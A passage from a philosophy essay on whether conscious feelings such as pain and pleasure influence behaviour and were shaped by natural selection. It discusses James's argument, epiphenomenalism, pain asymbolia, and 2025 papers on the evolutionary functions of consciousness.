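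The blindsight patient's behaviour fits several arrangements of the brain. Information may have to pass through experience to reach the reasoning system, as in a model that Block takes from the psychologist Daniel Schacter. Experience and the reasoning system may be the same thing. Or information may reach the reasoning system first and then produce an experience that has no effect on action. In all three arrangements, the patient ignores the glass if damage stops the information early enough.

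Block thinks the inference contains some truth. Experience and access almost always come and go together, which suggests a close connection. But he calls it a bold hypothesis that losing experience causes the loss of access, and that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

People born unable to feel pain often burn themselves or break bones without noticing. Many of them have a genetic fault that stops their nerves from sending the danger signal, so they lack the information as well as the pain. Although these cases seem to provide better evidence than blindsight, the injuries don't show which of the two would have protected them.

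The surgeon Paul Brand came closer to separating information from pain. Leprosy had numbed his patients' hands and feet, so his team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that sounded a warning tone. Patients often ignored the tone, so the team replaced it with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. Patients then switched the device off when they wanted to get on with a task.

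The warning tone shows that information alone may not be enough to change what people do, and the shocks show that even an unpleasant feeling may not be enough if people can turn it off. The patients lacked a signal with strong control over their behaviour. Ordinary pain has that control, but we can't tell from Brand's devices whether it comes from how pain feels or from how the nervous system is wired.

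### Why harmful things hurt

The philosopher and psychologist William James gave what is still the best-known argument that feelings influence behaviour. Starvation, suffocation, burns and working when exhausted are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings influence behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating might hold its head under water and, by James's estimate, die within four or five minutes.

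If feelings do nothing, natural selection can't explain why harmful things hurt. An animal that found burning thrilling would pull away from the fire just as fast as one that found it agonising, and would leave just as many descendants. The match between pain and harm would then be a remarkable coincidence. James admitted exceptions, such as the pleasures of drunkenness, but he thought they concerned experiences that weren't vital or weren't universal.

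The argument needs one more assumption, which is easy to miss. Suppose that feelings do influence behaviour, and that animals differ both in how damage feels and in what the feeling makes them do:

| How damage feels | What the feeling makes the animal do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | Pull away | Survives |
| Unpleasant | Stay | Dies |
| Pleasant | Pull away | Survives |
| Pleasant | Stay | Dies |

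Natural selection removes animals that stay near what damages them, but not animals that find damage pleasant and pull away anyway. So the fact that feelings have effects wouldn't be enough to explain why harmful things hurt. James also has to assume that unpleasant feelings tend to drive animals away and pleasant ones tend to attract them. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, whose work Solms and colleagues cite, defends an assumption of this kind. On her view, feelings have the effects they do because of how they feel.

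An interactionist can accept this and say that unpleasantness repels by its nature. That explains the match between feelings and benefits very well. But non-physical feelings would then have to alter what happens in the brain, and James himself did not solve the problem of how they could.

Identity theorists can explain why unpleasant feelings go with harm if they think unpleasantness *is* a state's tendency to make an animal avoid something. On this view, which is close to functionalism, no animal could find damage pleasant but always try to avoid it. If, instead, an identity theorist thinks unpleasantness is a particular pattern of nerve activity, whatever it makes the animal do, then evolution could have connected the pattern for pleasure to the muscles that pull the hand away. Feelings would still have many effects, but the theorist couldn't explain why the unpleasant ones go with harm.

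Epiphenomenalists usually answer James by saying that feelings are by-products of evolution. Natural selection favoured brain states that make animals avoid damage, and those brain states happen to produce unpleasant feelings. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a version of this reply in 1982, before he abandoned epiphenomenalism.

Klein argues that feelings about vital needs don't look like by-products. James thought the paralysing fear of heights was a by-product, because it varies greatly from person to person and does more harm than good. Feelings about vital needs vary much less. Almost everyone would find passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips, and the greater pain usually goes with the greater threat. Bodily needs also have their own feelings, such as thirst when someone is dehydrated. Biologists normally treat such complexity and precision as signs of natural selection.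 For example, they concluded that the pecten, an elaborate structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation before they had a good idea of what it did.

This is a good reason to look for a function, but a pattern can be precise without natural selection having favoured it directly. The shadow of a hand has five fingers in the right places because it copies the hand. If a law of nature makes pain stronger whenever the brain's avoidance response is stronger, pains will be as well graded as the responses that selection has shaped. Selection also needs variation to work on, and if such a law fixes how every brain state feels, two animals with the same brain states can't differ in their feelings.

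Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten kinds of vital harm, and each has an independent, even chance of feeling pleasant or unpleasant. The chance that all ten feel unpleasant is 1 in 1,024. But if one law gives every avoidance state the same kind of feeling, and that feeling is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, the chance rises to 1 in 2.

The epiphenomenalist still has to accept, without explanation, that the law links avoidance with unpleasant feelings. That is a real weakness, but not the enormous coincidence that James described. Klein reports that Joseph Corabi defended James's argument in 2008 but had rejected it by 2014. William Robinson then defended it against Corabi, although he also rejects it.

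### Swapping pleasure and pain

Solms and colleagues rely on the assumption behind James's argument when they claim that exchanging pleasure for pain would be fatal. There are two ways to imagine the exchange.

If surgeons exchanged the brain states that underlie a person's pleasure and pain, along with everything those states make her do, she would reach towards the fire, spit out her food and soon die. But such an exchange can be fatal whether or not the states are felt, as the two-need circuit with swapped sensor wires showed.

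Alternatively, only the felt qualities might be swapped, while every cause and effect stayed the same. The woman would snatch her hand from the fire, scream and tell a doctor how much it hurt, while feeling delighted. This swap wouldn't be dangerous. If it seems dangerous, that is because we expect delight to attract her to the fire. So the argument assumes that a feeling's quality and its power to motivate go together, which is most of what it needs to prove.

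Pain still differs from colour. Someone who had seen red and green the other way round since birth would have learned to call ripe tomatoes "red" and to stop at red lights. People learn most of what they do with colours, so they could learn to do the same things with different experiences. But a newborn baby doesn't have to learn to object to pain. Solms could say that the baby objects because pain is bad in itself. It could also be that evolution wired the baby's danger signals to crying and pulling away, and would have done so however those signals felt.

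Some medical cases show that the sensation of pain can occur without its usual unpleasantness, and that wanting can outlast pleasure. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it, and they may smile when a doctor pricks them. Some people with addictions crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

It is much harder to find someone who finds a sensation thoroughly unpleasant but has no wish for it to stop. If nobody is like this, unpleasantness and motivation may be connected as closely as Solms thinks. But they could be connected because unpleasantness motivates us, because it is a kind of motivation, or because the brain activity that motivates us also produces unpleasantness. An epiphenomenalist can accept the last explanation.

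### What feelings might have evolved to do

If feelings do help animals to survive, we should be able to say how. In November 2025 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* devoted an issue to the evolutionary functions of consciousness. In its introduction, *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) ask what problem or problems consciousness evolved to solve.

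Flanagan and Polger had warned thirty years earlier against assuming that consciousness evolved because of something it did. Humans can have a trait that evolution didn't select for. Human blood is red, for example, but not because redness helped our ancestors to survive.

Singer and Damasio propose that feelings motivate an animal to correct dangerous changes in its body and to make the most of beneficial ones. Someone with an infection loses energy, runs a fever and feels ill all over, and how bad they feel roughly matches how severe the infection is. The feeling motivates them to rest and protect themselves until they recover.

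Singer and Damasio connect this function with the sparse insulation of the nerves that monitor the body. Most fibres in the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut, have little or no myelin, the fatty layer that insulates faster nerves. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore influence them along their length, and neighbouring fibres may influence one another. Singer and Damasio think this gives the brain a continuous, graded picture of the body, unlike the brief, separate pulses that carry most information about the outside world.

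These nerves may well be good at monitoring the body, but a mercury thermometer also gives a continuous, graded reading. The vagus nerve carries information about blood pressure too, which people don't normally feel. So this kind of signalling isn't enough to make a signal felt, even in humans.

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, distinguish basic arousal, general alertness and reflexive consciousness (self-consciousness). On their account, basic arousal alarms the body and intervenes in its slower self-regulation when survival is at stake, while general alertness helps with more advanced learning and decisions.

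Dividing consciousness up like this is sensible, because a burn and a difficult decision may call for different kinds of help. But an alarm only has to be fast and hard to ignore. A fire alarm interrupts whatever people are doing without feeling anything, and Newen and Montemayor need to explain why an animal's internal alarm couldn't also work without feeling.

Moncoucy, Dołęga, Tallon-Baudry and Cleeremans suggest that feelings began as rough signals of how good or bad something was for survival. As Fitch and colleagues summarise the proposal, animals then began to pursue the feelings themselves. The authors compare this with sexual selection, which can exaggerate a trait such as a peacock's tail until it becomes a burden. The proposal would help explain why people seek pleasures that do them no good. But the agents Metoyer trained could also earn reward without meeting their needs, and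 there is little reason to think they felt any pleasure.

### Feathers that happen to be blue

All these proposals connect feeling with valence. In *Consciousness at sea*, a paper in the same issue, Mikhalevich (2025) argues that valence could be an adaptation even if feeling isn't. On her account, feeling is an adaptation only if it belongs to the same trait as valence. Otherwise it looks like a by-product of natural selection for valence.

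Whether categorising requires feeling depends partly on what valence is. On one view, valence is a felt quality, so every state with valence is conscious. On another, it is a representation of how good or bad something is for the organism, which could be unconscious. Some sea slugs have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and makes them approach or avoid it. If that circuit produces valence, these slugs have feelings on the first view but may have none on the second.

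Mikhalevich argues that even if every state with valence had to be felt, the feeling might not help guide behaviour. Suppose that all birds' feathers were blue because of a quirk in how they develop. The blueness would play no part in flight, because the birds would fly just as well if their feathers were another colour.

This states clearly what advocates of an adaptive function have to show, but it is hard to test experimentally. Researchers can test whether a feather's colour affects flight by dyeing it, but nobody knows how to remove the feeling from a state while leaving its valence and everything else in place. If feeling and valence are identical, removing one without the other is impossible.

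Mikhalevich points out that feathers may have evolved first for warmth and only later helped birds to fly. Feelings could likewise have appeared as a by-product and later become useful, so showing that they began as a by-product wouldn't show that they do nothing now. Epiphenomenalists can't accept this account, because feelings could become useful only if they had effects.

In *Pondering “consciousness”— but begging the question of sentience*, a blog post he wrote with ChatGPT, Harnad complains that almost every chapter of the issue misses the hard problem. The contributors describe things that organisms can do, such as learning flexibly or choosing actions, and assume that the organisms must feel something to do them. He includes Singer and Damasio, and Newen and Montemayor, in this criticism, and asks why an unfelt mechanism couldn't perform each function.

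Harnad's complaint is fair where authors say that a function *requires* feeling. For example, Singer and Damasio claim that an animal has to know about its feelings for them to guide it. This doesn't rule out guidance by a signal that isn't a feeling. Solms and colleagues' stronger claims are open to the same complaint.

Requiring that no other mechanism could do the same job is too demanding as a general test of whether feelings have a function. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though a machine can do it too. If feelings guide behaviour in animals, then guiding behaviour is something they do, whether or not another mechanism could have done it. Harnad accepts in his post that feeling surely plays a part in learning and decisions. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that there is no causal room for feeling, unless feelings are among the physical causes.

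### What the past can tell us

The remaining difficulty is evidence. De Weerd and Dung (2025) argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that ideas about evolution can't be the main evidence for what consciousness is or does. Such ideas can help researchers form hypotheses, and can help in other ways, but the main evidence has to come from experiments and observations on humans and other living animals.

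Their main example is the philosopher Walter Veit, who proposes that consciousness arose during the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared more than 500 million years ago. On his theory, consciousness helps animals cope with "pathological complexity", roughly how hard it is to balance the competing demands of their way of life. Feelings of pleasure and pain provide a common currency for comparing options, much as they do in Cabanac's theory.

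If Cambrian animals faced harder choices than their ancestors, that would explain why they needed better ways to compare their options. It wouldn't show that they evolved feelings unless we already had a reason to think that feelings do the comparing. The difficulty of the choices can't provide that reason, because the invented circuit that cubes each need and adds the results makes such comparisons without any apparent feeling.

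In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit responds to a similar criticism from de Weerd by saying that he never meant to do without evidence from humans. Biologists who study the evolution of eyes use what they know about human eyes, and nobody accuses them of abandoning Darwin. He also thinks theories based mainly on people are likely to mistake peculiarities of human consciousness for features of all consciousness.

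These points are reasonable, and they make the disagreement smaller than it first seems. But eyes are easier to study in this way than feelings, because biologists can usually tell whether an animal has eyes without deciding what they are for. Cambrian fossils show that some animals had eyes, legs and claws, but they don't show whether those animals felt pain when they lost a leg.
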